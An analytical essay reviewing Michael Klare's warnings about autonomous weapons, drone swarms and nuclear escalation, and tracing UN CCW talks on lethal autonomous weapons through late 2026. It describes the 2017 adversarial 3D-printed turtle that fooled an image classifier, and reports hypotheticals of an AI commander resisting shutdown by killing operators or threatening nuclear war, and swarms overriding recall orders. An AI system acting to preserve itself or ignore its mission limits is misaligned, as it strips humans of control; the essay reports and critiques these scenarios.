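The human role has therefore shrunk, mostly because people give each decision less time and attention. Even in Ukraine, the most automated battlefield, a typical strike by one small piloted drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack, according to CSIS. Klare acknowledged in a later essay, *The Killer Robots Are Here. It’s Time to Be Worried* (2024), that the drones in Ukraine and Gaza "remain largely under human control".

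### The turtle and the rifle

Klare cites a 2017 experiment as evidence that software is easy to fool. Anish Athalye and colleagues, members of a student research group at MIT, 3D-printed a turtle with a shell pattern designed to make a widely used Google image classifier label it a rifle. They calculated the pattern from the classifier's inner workings and tested it on simulated views from many angles and distances, so that it would work from most viewpoints. In 100 photographs of the printed turtle, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, another wrong object in 16 and a turtle in only two.

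Klare attributes such errors to "slight deviations from standardized representations", which makes the software sound more fragile than the experiment showed it to be. An ordinary printed turtle did not confuse the classifier. The group needed a carefully designed pattern and full access to the software, which an enemy would rarely have. An enemy would probably also want the opposite result, a weapon that looks harmless. Still, the experiment proved that a solid object, not only an altered digital image, could fool a classifier.

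Ordinary changes of scene may be a bigger problem for armies than deliberate tricks. In 2021 *Defense One* reported on an experimental US Air Force program that had learned to spot a missile from a slanting angle. When officers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%. Allowing a weapon to fire only when the program was at least 90% confident would have given little protection against such errors.

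Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, and much less often in snow, compared with 84% for the Army's human analysts. AI has improved a lot since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. Soldiers in Ukraine routinely use target recognition, which suggests that they find it useful but doesn't show how often it is wrong. Klare's third warning was sound when he wrote it, for a broader reason than his example suggests. Judging how far it applies to current weapons would require test results that armed forces seldom publish.

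### Could a drone swarm start a nuclear war?

Klare's most serious warning concerns second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that a country expects to survive a first attack so that it can retaliate. Russia and China rely partly on missile submarines and on mobile launchers that move around on land. His argument has five steps:

1. The United States sends out large numbers of drones to look for these weapons.
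2. The drones find them, or seem likely to.
3. Russia or China detects the swarm.
4. Its leaders conclude that an American first strike is coming.
5. They launch their missiles before they lose them.

The last step in Klare's argument, from the tracking of Russian or Chinese submarines by drones to a nuclear launch, is the weakest. American submarines would also survive, so a launch would bring nuclear retaliation, and leaders would be accepting a near-certain disaster to avoid a possible one. They could instead sink the drones, which have no one aboard, or move the submarines and warn Washington to stop. Klare claims only that leaders "could feel pressured" to launch, which is plausible, but he doesn't give most of the argument for it.

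The second step is also doubtful, because submarines are hard to find. To use invented numbers, suppose a submarine patrols an area of 3 million square kilometres and a drone can detect it from 5 kilometres away. Each drone would cover about 79 square kilometres at any moment, so watching the whole area at once would take about 38,000 drones. A hundred drones moving at 20 kilometres an hour would need about six days to sweep it once, and in that time the submarine could move into areas they had already searched.

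DARPA designed *Sea Hunter* to trail submarines continuously, and a drone waiting outside a port could start following one as it left. But an attacker would have to keep track of every submarine at once. If four were at sea and the chance of keeping track of each was 90%, there would still be about a one in three chance of losing at least one, which could then retaliate. Mobile launchers on land can hide in tunnels or among decoys, and drones looking for them would have to enter the airspace of a nuclear power.

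These difficulties should make an American first strike less tempting, but they are less reassuring to Russian and Chinese leaders, who may not know how well the drones work and might assume the worst. Klare's argument depends only on those leaders fearing a first strike.

Recent attacks are somewhat reassuring. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb hit bases that housed nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. According to Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war, which also ended without nuclear use. But neither case fully tests Klare's scenario. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up an attack with, and Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles.

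Klare made a stronger version of the argument in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020). In this version, the swarms also attack radars and command centres that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, a problem the nuclear analyst James Acton calls "entanglement". An army has good reasons to destroy such sites in a conventional war, and many are much easier to find than a submarine. The country under attack could mistake the loss of its warning and command systems for the start of a nuclear strike. Klare proposed agreements to prevent swarm attacks on missile submarines and mobile missiles, and to ban attacks on nuclear command systems. His 2023 report for the Arms Control Association repeated both proposals almost word for word, as the quotations in Wilkins's *New Report Unpacks Dangers of Emerging Military Tech* (2023) show.

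By 2024 Klare was more worried about what swarms might do without orders. His essay that year describes "emergent behavior", in which many machines following simple rules produce a pattern that nobody programmed. He fears that a swarm might invent its own tactics and destroy communications that nuclear forces use, which is a reasonable extension of his 2020 argument. He then suggests that a swarm might override its instructions to return to base, or turn on its own side, and ends with the possible extinction of humanity. He cites no test in which a swarm ignored the limits of its mission, which is very different from taking an unexpected route to a permitted target.

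### AI in command

Jonathan Rodriguez, the founder of a company that made computerised glasses, thought Klare had missed a greater danger. In a letter to *Arms Control Today*, published in *Keep Human Control Over New Weapons* (2019), he argued that AI would soon be better than people at military strategy, as it already was at poker, and that governments would then be tempted to let it decide when to escalate. Such a system might bluff recklessly because it had nothing to lose. If its makers instead gave it an instinct for self-preservation, it might kill anyone who tried to switch it off, or threaten nuclear war to protect itself.

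"Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War" did omit automated command, although a later article in Klare's series was devoted to it. In 2020 he listed AI that advises commanders as one of four developments that could lead to nuclear war, along with swarms, hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks. He warned that machines with little ability to assess political context might recommend extreme responses to ambiguous signals.

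Rodriguez's comparison with poker is weak. Poker has fixed rules and known stakes, and a program can practise on millions of hands. No one has comparable experience of nuclear crises, and the sides may not agree on what is at stake. He also cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 did not believe a computer's warning of an American attack, and suggests that mercy may have influenced Petrov's decision. Petrov later explained that a real attack was unlikely to have begun with only five missiles. A machine could apply that rule, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

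The letter's most extreme scenario, in which an AI losing power uses its last milliseconds to launch nuclear weapons at the whole planet, assumes that someone has already given it control of those weapons. Kimball describes a more likely danger, in which leaders keep formal control but have little time and trust a machine's advice too much. The AI might list a few military responses and leave out a diplomatic one. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

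## What became of its proposals for control?

When Klare wrote, diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for five years. The CCW's parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up the Group of Governmental Experts. Klare counted about two dozen states supporting a ban, and named Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as the main countries that had stopped the parties from considering one.

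### Three strategies, and two more

The ban would have covered developing, deploying and using fully autonomous weapons. Supporters argued that only a ban would prevent violations of the laws of war, and that it would also make unintended escalation less likely. Opponents replied that engineers could make the weapons intelligent enough to obey the law, so governments should not restrict them. Klare leaves the exchange there, but the opponents' reply does not address escalation. A swarm that obeyed the laws of war perfectly could still alarm Russia or China by following their missile submarines.

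The Franco-German declaration would have affirmed human control. Under its code of conduct, people would remain responsible for the weapons and be able to disable any that malfunctioned. States would also test new systems openly before deploying them. Some thought this was the best option because a total ban might be unattainable. Supporters of a ban objected that it would not stop an arms race or keep unpredictable weapons out of service. Klare makes the code sound stronger than it was when he writes that states "could be required" to test their systems, because the code was not binding.

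The third strategy was to appeal to ethics, on the ground that only people can justify taking a life. Klare gives no argument against this strategy, but a government that opposes a ban is unlikely to accept one for moral reasons. At the time, the Pentagon was drafting its own principles for the ethical use of AI, so it evidently thought autonomous weapons were compatible with ethics.

Lisa Bergstrom, a technology and security specialist in California, added two strategies in a letter that the Arms Control Association published in April 2019. One was a CCW protocol that would regulate the weapons without banning them, for example by requiring that an operator always be able to take over. The other was a ban negotiated outside the CCW, as the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty was.

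She favoured a protocol because she thought rules would achieve little without the countries with the most advanced programmes. A declaration or an appeal to ethics would be too weak to influence them, and a treaty made elsewhere would probably be too strict for them to join. She would have preferred a complete ban but considered regulation more realistic.

Her letter is inconsistent about treaties outside the CCW. She writes that negotiating one "will likely be impossible", but takes hope from the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, both of which governments negotiated outside it. She presumably means that an outside treaty that includes the major military powers is impossible, which is more defensible.

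### Slow progress to 2023

In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. One was that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained", as CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) notes. This is a weaker requirement than human control, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody can stop.

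Many states hoped that the December 2021 review conference would start negotiations. Instead, it scheduled two more weeks of expert meetings, according to a document of the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS, 2022).

In February 2023, the United States issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy that was close to the Franco-German proposal. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. Like the code Klare described, it calls for testing and for a way to deactivate systems that don't work as intended. But it calls for oversight by senior officials, not a person's control over each attack, and neither Russia nor China endorsed it, so it did little about the rivalry that worried him.

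The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. Earlier that year, Secretary-General António Guterres had urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office. The CCW's parties told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let the group draft possible contents for a treaty without deciding whether the instrument would be one.

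### From a ban to two tiers

Many supporters of new law who once sought a ban on all autonomous weapons now want to prohibit some and restrict the rest, a position known as the two-tier approach. Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning for a total ban when Klare quoted it, now wants to prohibit weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control or that target people. It would allow others only under meaningful human control.

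The change makes sense because the definitions are so broad. A ban on every weapon that can select and attack targets by itself might cover the Phalanx gun, which few navies would give up. The second tier is also close to Bergstrom's idea of a protocol that stops short of a ban.

Growth in support is hard to measure because the counts cover different proposals. In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument. Klare's figure of two dozen was for states that supported a ban, so the fairer comparison is with the more than 100 states that wanted a binding instrument in 2018.

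The expert group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put both tiers into a draft that he revised throughout the talks. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines autonomous weapons as combinations of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person sets its target description, so the definition would include Klare's drone hunting for an "adult male armed with gun". A 2024 draft, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025), covered systems that "identify and/or select" targets. The later wording requires both, which might exclude a weapon that chooses among targets a person has already identified.

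The first tier prohibits weapons that by their nature are indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and weapons that nobody could use lawfully. It also forbids using a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Schmitt and Thurnher apply nearly the same tests under existing law, so a government could accept this tier and believe it had given up nothing. The tier does not include the ban on targeting people that Human Rights Watch and the ICRC both want.

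The second tier has more new content. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that leaves open how much control each context needs. The draft lists ways to provide it:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Users limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- The system cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, even by learning.
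- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The word "should" applies to the whole list, so even in a treaty these measures would be closer to advice than to obligations. The item on deactivation is also weaker than what Bergstrom demanded, because a drone with a self-destruct timer would satisfy it even if no operator could call the drone back. Read literally, the limit to military objects would protect soldiers as well as civilians, but it is hard to believe every government read it that way.

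On accountability, the draft uses the stronger word "must". States must ensure that individuals answer for how they use these weapons, and must have effective ways to investigate possible violations. This could help where an officer was reckless and the army would rather not investigate, but it would not close the gap that Human Rights Watch describes, where nobody was at fault. Klare's third strategy remains in a paragraph repeating the Martens clause and in a request for "due regard for ethical considerations".

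### What the United States and Russia cut

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. By then 76 states had offered to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the membership. But, as Automated Decision Research acknowledges, they had endorsed versions from before the final week, when the text became much weaker.

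Human Rights Watch lists what was cut from the draft before the report was adopted. The adopted report no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons or to ethical considerations. It covers only international humanitarian law, whereas the draft had referred to international law in general. It also drops the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, although these had entered the draft only after December.

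The *Washington Post* reported that American and Russian diplomats had pushed for the cuts on the last day. They also removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's summary of the *Post*'s story, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). A summary by China's state news agency, Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that this happened in a closed session with the UN's cameras off. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. China's state media have an obvious interest in such a story, but Austria also complained publicly about "fundamental changes" that a few delegations made at the last minute.

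The American position is odd because, as Tan points out, several of the deleted provisions resemble rules in the Pentagon's own 2023 directive. Perhaps Washington was willing to follow such rules as a policy it could rewrite, as it was already doing, but not to let other governments hold it to them. It said that existing law already governs the conduct of war. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the American position had hardened over six months and that Washington now preferred something like guidelines to a treaty. Russia, India and Turkey agreed.

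The definition also changed from a "functionally integrated" combination in the draft to weapons and components "operating together" that can attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new wording is looser, so a sensor that might pass data to an autonomous weapon could count as part of it and then need its own legal review. The chair maintained that the meaning was the same. Governments may therefore have agreed on the wording while disagreeing about which systems it covers.

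Human Rights Watch still thought the report was a sufficient basis for a treaty, because it says that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply.

### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The November 2026 review conference had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the expert group to negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft that year, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. The ICRC had also asked for negotiations in 2027 on a binding instrument.

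Russia had already explained its opposition at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that each state should decide how to keep control of its weapons. The delegate also said the expert group should remain "a forum for discussions". China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", which committed it to neither side.

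Austria told the same meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. Britain, one of the three countries Klare had accused of blocking a protocol, now welcomed the report and wanted a mandate that built on it, but did not call for a treaty.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed mandate shrank during the week. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account is partisan, though news reports agree with it on the result.

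| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
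| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

A clear majority had backed the first version. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, and it also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". The United States had helped weaken the text earlier in the week, but Løvold attributes the final refusal to Russia alone.

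The conference ended on 21 November. ABC News reported that the parties have until 2028 to work out an accord. The *Guardian*, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), wrote that the accord "may not carry any legal obligations".

The verb may matter less than the all-night argument over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 the Assembly adopted that convention. The word "instrument" does not rule out a treaty either, since the CCW's parties used it in 2002 for what became a binding protocol on explosive remnants of war. The greater loss is that the mandate mentions neither a protocol nor any prohibitions, because opponents can now spend two years disputing whether to have new rules at all.

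Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). That is generous, but the expert group's mandate was about to expire, and without a new one the talks would have had no agreed way to continue.

### Would a treaty work without the major powers?

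Løvold concludes that governments serious about new rules must now seek them outside the CCW. The General Assembly is one possible place, because no single country can veto its decisions. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, has voted on autonomous weapons each year since 2023:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
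| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third. These majorities would be large enough to start treaty negotiations, but none of the resolutions started them. A government can also vote for more discussion without intending to join a treaty.

The landmine treaty suggests what an agreement can achieve without the major powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 countries did, and the legal trade in anti-personnel mines has almost ended. Then in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving because they feared a Russian attack. Such a treaty seems to hold best among countries that do not expect to fight countries outside it.

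Autonomous weapons would be harder to regulate than mines. An inspector can recognise a mine, but two drones that look identical may differ only in their software, which an army can change overnight. Armies that face heavy jamming would also be reluctant to give up autonomous weapons.

Bergstrom favored the CCW because, she argued, rules need the agreement of the countries with the most advanced weapons. Seven years later the United States and Russia still refuse to agree, so the CCW has not yet delivered the main advantage she saw in it. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would probably not persuade them either, but they could not weaken it. Its members could decide among themselves how much human control to require, and refuse to buy weapons that fall short. If Belgium joined, its NATO allies might also have to consider those rules when planning operations with Belgian forces.
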